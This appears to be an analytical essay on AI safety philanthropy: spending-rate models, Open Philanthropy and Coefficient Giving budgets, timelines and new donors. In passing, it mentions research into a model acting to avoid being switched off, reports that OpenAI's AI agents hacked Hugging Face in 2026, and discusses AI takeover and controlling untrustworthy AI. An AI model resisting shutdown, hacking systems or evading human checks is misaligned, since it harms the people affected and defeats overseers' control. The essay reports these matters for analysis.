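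The model combines research and influence into one measure of preparedness, in which each can partly replace the other. An S-shaped curve converts preparedness into a chance of success, so extra work helps most when the world is moderately prepared, and little when it is very badly prepared or almost safe. For each year, the model multiplies the chance of success by the chance that AGI arrives that year, and discounts the result by 2% a year to account for other catastrophes. A computer searches for the spending schedule that maximises the total over all years.

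An optional "fire alarm" lets the funder learn exactly when AGI will arrive and spend heavily just before it does. Cook and Corlouer guessed that this period might last six months and that the funder could spend only 10% of its money, with poor returns, since people might panic and the most useful work might happen inside secretive labs. Even with these limits, the fire alarm raised the score by 36%. With a full year's warning and 20% of the money spent, the score rose by 56%. The main results don't include the fire alarm, so any money unspent when AGI arrives is wasted.

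The table gives the recommended average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital, followed by the improvement in the score over spending 4% a year forever. If AGI arrived immediately, the chance of success would be 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
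| Easy | 25%; 37.6% better | 18%; 18.4% better | 15%; 11.8% better |
| Medium | 30%; 39.3% better | 12%; 14.9% better | 10%; 12.0% better |
| Hard | 35%; 12.3% better | 8%; 5.9% better | 5–6.5%; 1.6% better |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI safety, and in some cases up to 35%. They thought donors had committed $4 billion to AI safety, so these rates would mean spending $200 million and $1.4 billion a year. They estimated that the actual rate was at most 3%. For example, Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and they assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion was meant for that purpose.

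They summarize the improvement over 4% spending as 15–50%, but only three of the nine cases in their table, which they say gives lower bounds, reach 15%. The improvement over a funder that spends exactly its investment returns is usually 5–15%. These gains are relative, so at a chance of success of about 32%, which the model gives with the full starting budget, a 15% improvement is worth about four percentage points.

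### How far to trust the high rates

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook reported spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". A comment from a reader, Vasco Grilo, helped prompt Cook to add a test in November 2022 that used ranges for nearly all the inputs. In that test, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook still concluded that donors were spending too little, although a constant 4%, which had looked poor in many of the main results, was within the best range in this test.

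This test included a fire alarm, and Cook expected removing it to raise the recommended spending rate. In the main model, however, adding a fire alarm had raised the rate. Cook and Corlouer did not explain the difference, so it remains unclear how a final burst of spending affects the right rate today.

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research by people the funder does not pay. They argued that the omission hardly matters if there is little such research, and that the funder's own schedule hardly matters if there is a lot. The cases in between are harder. Another weakness is that the model assumes returns diminish at the same rate every year. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that grantmakers were short of staff and of projects that could use large sums, and that these shortages would probably ease. If they do, money spent later will achieve more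 than the model assumes, which weakens the case for a fast start.

They also built a simpler model that separates building up people, skills and trust from using them on direct work. In this model, the best policy is to use no more than about 3% of this capacity a year if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. A funder could follow that policy and still spend money quickly if most of it went to building the field.

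Cook and Corlouer recommend faster spending than Dickens mainly because they give leftover money no value. Dickens made the same assumption in an earlier draft, which also recommended much faster spending. Another reason is that Cook and Corlouer expected the money committed to AI safety to grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% over time, so a funder that spent 12% a year would initially still get richer. Dickens assumed only market returns. When Cook and Corlouer tried lower growth, the recommended rate fell but stayed above what donors were spending.

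The models also assume different returns to research. Dickens's funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so it can wait until AGI is close and then buy a great deal. Cook and Corlouer's funder gains so little from a sudden increase in spending that it has to start early. Within their model, however, less steeply diminishing returns led to faster spending, so steeper ones do not always favour speed.

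### The money shrinks

Cook and Corlouer's 20% growth rate depended heavily on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They estimated that donors linked to effective altruism had $10 billion in 2015 and $32.3 billion by 2022, of which $17 billion was Bankman-Fried's. Without him, the 2022 total would have been $15.3 billion, and growth about 6% a year.

FTX collapsed less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published their model. The staff of its philanthropic Future Fund resigned, writing in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) that they could no longer process grants. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with a tenth of the money spends a smaller share of it, because it must save before it can reach the steep part of the curve.

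That month Open Philanthropy paused most new long-termist commitments, including those for AI safety, though it still made some urgent grants. It had no money in FTX, but groups that had relied on the Future Fund now needed another funder. Its own capital had also fallen, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and more people were seeking grants.

The pause lasted until around the end of December. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky 2023) described how Open Philanthropy then set a new bar for funding. Staff ranked nearly all its long-termist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They sorted the list into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. Open Philanthropy decided to fund the top four tiers,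 and the fifth under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of its recent long-termist spending would have qualified for the top four tiers, and about 70% for the top five. Karnofsky's single best guess was that 55% would have met the new bar.

Open Philanthropy asked how much it could spend each year if the long-termist money had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, spending 8% of the starting capital each year would use up the money in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% in about 50. Karnofsky wrote that long-termist spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which implies it was then about 4% a year. That is close to the bottom of the range Cook's test favoured, although the 4% covers pandemics and other long-termist work as well as AI.

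The calculation did not include an arrival date for AI. In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030. A funder that began the 20-year plan in 2023 would still have about three-quarters of its starting capital in 2030, and one that spent 4% a year would have slightly more than it started with.

Karnofsky agreed that in theory the bar should come from comparing each grant with the last dollar. But no attempt he had made or seen had produced advice he trusted enough to override his informal judgment, and he thought staff time was better spent on finding and assessing grants. Several readers asked him to publish the ranking so that applicants could see where the bar was. People from four organisations said they would be happy for others to learn their tiers.

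### A bar that moves with the markets

GiveWell's charities also lost expected funding. In 2021 Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give them $500 million in each of the next two years. GiveWell (2023) announced that they would instead receive $300 million for 2023 to 2025, or $100 million a year. Open Philanthropy thought as highly of GiveWell's recommendations as before, but it had fewer assets, was moving money towards other areas, and had already promised about three-quarters of its 2024 global health and wellbeing budget to its own programmes. GiveWell had expanded its research in the hope of raising $1 billion a year by 2025, and now expected to leave some programmes unfunded that could save a life for about $7,500.

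Raising the funding bar after a loss makes sense if the loss is permanent, because a poorer funder's last dollar does more good. But a share price can recover in a year or two, while a research group that loses its funding may break up permanently. One reader of the November announcement urged Open Philanthropy to increase long-termist spending substantially for about a year. Another argued that a funder that expects to lower its bar later should lower it now, but agreed that a large and unexpected loss called for a somewhat higher bar.

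Large swings in funding are also hard on charities. Karnofsky had warned of this in 2016, when he wanted to avoid changes of more than $100 million a year, and the reduction from the 2021 plan was four times that. A funder can reduce such swings by basing its plans on its average wealth over several years, or by promising money in advance, as Open Philanthropy did with GiveWell's three-year grant.

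Despite the higher bar, Karnofsky expected total long-termist funding to stay level or rise over the next few years, because so many good projects had lost their other funders.

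## 2024–2026: Spending and criticism as AI timelines shortened

Karnofsky stepped down as chief executive in 2023 to work on AI safety full-time, leaving Alexander Berger in sole charge. The next March, Berger (2024) announced in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that over the next few years Open Philanthropy would try to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks, its new name for its long-termist work. It would keep the higher bar it had set in 2023 and spend more only if enough grants met that bar. By autumn 2026, it expected to commit about six times as much to AI safety that year as it had in 2024.

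### What the funder spent

The size of Open Philanthropy's AI safety budget depends on which grants are counted. Its grants database has a category for AI risks, but a separate team funds much of the training of new researchers. The database also generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the total in 2024.

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis of 107 grants in the AI category, found that annual funding rose unevenly, by an average of about $9 million a year, and projected $105 million for 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* repeats another outside count, in which AI safety received about $336 million from 2017 to 2024, or 12% of everything Open Philanthropy gave.

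| Year | AI safety grants ($ million) | What the figure covers | Giving to all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | AI risk | – |
| 2022 | 62 | Technical research, without evaluations | – |
| 2023 | 43 | Technical research, without evaluations | Over $750 million |
| 2024 | 46 | Technical research | About $700 million (implied) |
| 2024 | 168 | Technical research, security and field-building | As above |
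| 2025 | 157 | Technical research | Over $1 billion |
| 2025 | 351 | Technical research, security and field-building | As above |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 (expected) | Technical research, security and field-building | About $2 billion (expected) |

The 2021 figure comes from Cook and Corlouer, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from a tally by Tom Barnes that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The other figures are the funder's own. The funder also funds AI policy, but its widest category doesn't mention it.

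Barnes left out evaluations, which test what AI models can do, and projected that the remaining technical grants would fall to $10.8 million in 2024, 83% below 2022. Leaving out evaluations exaggerates the decline, because Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million in 2024 on better tests for AI agents. But even counting that money, it gave less to technical research in 2024 than it gave in 2022 excluding evaluations.

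Berger reported that the funder's assets had roughly halved during 2022 and then recovered half of the loss, leaving them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. If they were worth $17.8 billion at the end of 2021, the figure Cook and Corlouer used, about $13.4 billion remained in March 2024. Open Philanthropy's giving in 2023 was about 5.6% of that amount, close to the pace that would make the money last 50 years. The $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 would be 15%, although other donors now supply part of its giving and the fortune has probably changed in value.

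### Why technical grants lagged

Berger criticized this record most bluntly. In 2024 he wrote that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. Its grants in that area had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff handling them had only doubled. A year later, in Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, he called the pace of technical AI safety spending in 2024 "too slow" and said the funder was now catching up.

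Berger gave two reasons. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people, and a search for an outside expert to run its technical grants had failed. Its earlier technical grants had also been disappointing, and it had not noticed soon enough that better AI models were changing what such research could achieve. Researchers could now look in real systems for predicted dangers, such as a model acting to avoid being switched off. Berger left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster, partly because he did not know if enough good projects could use the money quickly.

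In 2025 the technical team asked for proposals on a list of research topics and simplified its approval process. It made more than 200 grants that year and more than tripled its giving. But Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Grantmakers had to choose between expanding existing groups and helping to start new ones. Helping to start groups takes more work per dollar, but the new groups could absorb far more money in 2027 and 2028.

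Spending rose anyway. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

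Coefficient Giving plans to keep growing as long as it finds projects worth funding. It has a team working on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, and it launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new AI safety organisations. It says staff time is still the main limit.

It is hard to judge how much a shortage of good grants explains the earlier pace. In 2024 Berger estimated that the pool of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year. At that rate, $168 million in 2024 would have grown to $252 million in 2025 and $378 million in 2026, far below the actual commitments. Accounting explains some of the difference, since the 2026 total includes multiyear grants, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. Better AI models also made more research possible. But the funder shortened its investigations and encouraged grantees to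 propose bigger budgets, and it could have done both sooner.

### Counting back from the new forecasts

In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Cotra's median in 2021 was about 2055, and the 2023 budget assumed that the long-termist money had to last 20 to 50 years. Some current timelines are much shorter. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

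Other forecasters still expect a long wait, at least for a broader milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The panel answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress.

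Cotra's view now lies between these. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said AI would probably become better than the top human experts at any task done remotely on a computer in the early 2030s. Her 2021 window of five to ten years before transformative AI referred to a different milestone, a jump in economic growth.

| Transformative AI arrives | Best years to spend, on Cotra's 2021 view | Position in December 2026 |
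|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2020–2025 | The window has closed |
| 2040 | 2030–2035 | The window opens in about three years |
| 2050 | 2040–2045 | The window opens in about 13 years |

If transformative AI arrives in 2030, spending should have peaked by 2025, and the funder was late. Its largest yearly commitment through 2025 was $351 million, about a third of what it expects to commit in 2026. If transformative AI arrives in 2040 or 2050, the funder is early, and a large reserve still makes sense.

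The year 2026 falls inside the window only if transformative AI arrives between 2031 and 2036, a range that overlaps with Cotra's new forecast. But the window was a judgment about when good grants would appear, and the funder's experience since then is some evidence about that timing. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the surge of grants in 2026 suggests that good opportunities can appear much closer to its arrival than Cotra expected.

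### Work that takes years

The case against saving for AI safety does not depend on AI arriving by a particular date. Money left over when AI arrives may be useless, as Cook and Corlouer assumed. Doing research and training researchers also take time.

Berger's best example is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to its forerunner, then a side project run by students. MATS had five fellows in its first group and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes several groups of around 100 a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder that had waited until 2025 could have offered far more money, but would have had fewer trained researchers to support.

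This is Karnofsky's 2011 argument about the return on a gift, except that the return comes from trained people instead of economic growth. But MATS was chosen as an example after it had succeeded. Berger's disappointment with earlier technical grants shows that other grants did worse, so MATS is weak evidence of the average return on early grants.

Grantmakers also take time to train. In May 2026 a Coefficient Giving recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people could find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. That figure is consistent with an estimate in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's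 grantmaking staff work on AI safety. If they had $1 billion to commit between them, each would handle about $33 million.

The writer Scott Alexander had asked why charities could not just hire more of the many bright young people who want such jobs, and he asked again in a comment on the post. One reason is that senior candidates are scarce. Berger wrote that some of the people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, and in 2024 he worried that new hires would be too junior. This explains why hiring is difficult now, but it is a weaker excuse for 2019 to 2022, when the funder could have spent a tiny fraction of its capital training junior staff who would have been experienced grantmakers by 2024.

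A faster start would have had drawbacks. Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some grants from the years when FTX money seemed plentiful. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford that critics mocked as a castle, and later asked the owner to sell it. Berger regretted the damage to other groups' reputations, but he did not think a grant was a mistake just because it fell below a bar set after FTX collapsed. He wrote that if expected funding halves and none of a funder's past grants fall below the new bar, the funder was not "spending aggressively enough before."

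### Buying research from AI systems

A late start would matter less if a funder could eventually buy research from AI systems. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why a funder could spend so much this way. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as it likes, with no recruitment or training. Sudden increases in spending would then waste much less money than in Cook and Corlouer's model.

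The plan requires a period in which AI can do the research and people still control the AI. Forethought expects this period to be longer if such AI arrives later, because progress after its arrival would probably be slower. If AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, Forethought thinks people would have little time to use these systems before far more capable ones appeared.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI in their safety work, but that they need to know when to trust the results. Checking everything slows the research, but without those checks people may give the AI systems enough power to take over. The usefulness of money saved for AI labour therefore depends on earlier research into supervising that labour, which is a reason to fund the research now. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70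 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

Forethought also disputes the argument that funders should concentrate on the shortest timelines because less time means more danger and fewer people working on the problem. It compares how much good an effort would do if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if AI does not take over, the future would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. An effort aimed at the 2027 case would therefore have to reduce the risk of AI takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to do as much good as a one-point reduction in the 2035 case.

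Forethought thinks some researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do that. Funders probably could not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. Forethought concludes that money aimed at preventing takeover does the most good towards the longer end of a two-to-ten-year range.

The note is rough and deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. Even if the future is worth 40% more in the 2035 case, a funder should favour 2027 if it is more than 1.4 times as likely as 2035, assuming a grant would reduce the risk equally in both cases. A funder that accepts both the note's argument for favouring 2035 and Cotra's argument about timing should be spending heavily now, because Cotra's window for an arrival in 2035 runs from 2025 to 2030.

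Another reason to wait is that savings that include shares in AI companies may grow fastest if AI arrives soon. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich in the 2027 case for this reason, but unable to spend most of its money effectively in time. Rising share prices are also a reason to spend more today, as they were in global health in 2021.

### New donors and the last dollar

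The value of Good Ventures' last dollar also depends on how much others give. Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes logarithmic returns, so doubling a field's funding halves the good done by one more dollar. Berger used this rule in 2024 to explain the effect of FTX's collapse. Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. The collapse cut expected funding for catastrophic risks by more than half, which more than doubled the estimated value of an extra dollar.

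In 2026 the same rule led to the opposite conclusion. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion a year across all causes.

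The estimates for individual funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion for AI safety in 2026, with some double counting. If the new donors gave the field 5% of their $40 billion each year, or $2 billion, total funding would rise to about $3.8 billion, and an extra dollar would do less than half as much good as in 2026. A dollar saved until then would have to more than double in value to do as much good as a dollar given in 2026. If the number of good projects also doubled, most of this loss would disappear. Coefficient Giving therefore wants to build up organisations before the money arrives. It argues that they need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

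The clearest sign that funders expect their last dollar to do less good is in global health. In July 2026, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reported that Coefficient Giving had lowered its bar that year from 2,000 to 1,000 units, reversing the increase that followed its losses in 2022. In November, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explained that Good Ventures was speeding up its giving because it expected that it and others would give much more in the future. Its modelling favours smooth funding over time, so it has reason to spend more before the expected surge. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* applied this reasoning to AI safety.

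New donors will not replace every grant. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, supports AI safety alongside health and other causes. Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies may be less willing to fund those companies' critics. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the developer site Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy. Good Ventures' money may remain especially valuable for such work.

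Much of the expected money is also far from reaching a charity.

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New philanthropic assets from the Anthropic and OpenAI listings | $370 billion | Ransohoff's estimate, made before either listing |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes, 2026 | $1 billion | Planned; it had announced $130 million in grants by the summer |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments, some of them for later years |
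| Coefficient Giving to GiveWell's recommendations, 2026 | $1 billion | Committed; it had funded grants worth $373 million by 30 November |

Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving might become, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money depended on the two listings. Anthropic has since gone public. A listing makes shares easier to sell, but their owners still have to decide to give the money away, and FTX showed that a funder can badly misjudge promised donations.

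Share prices may also fall. Austin Chen, founder of the grantmaking platform Manifund, asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher themselves. Another suggested that funding might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI progress would have slowed.

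By Berger's rule, however, the loss of other donors would make each remaining dollar more valuable, and slower progress would leave more time to use it. A reserve could then do a lot of good if its value had not crashed too. Chen suspects that Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. Berger wrote in 2024 that Moskovitz was gradually selling Meta shares to spread the risk, but moving that money into other AI companies would offer little protection.
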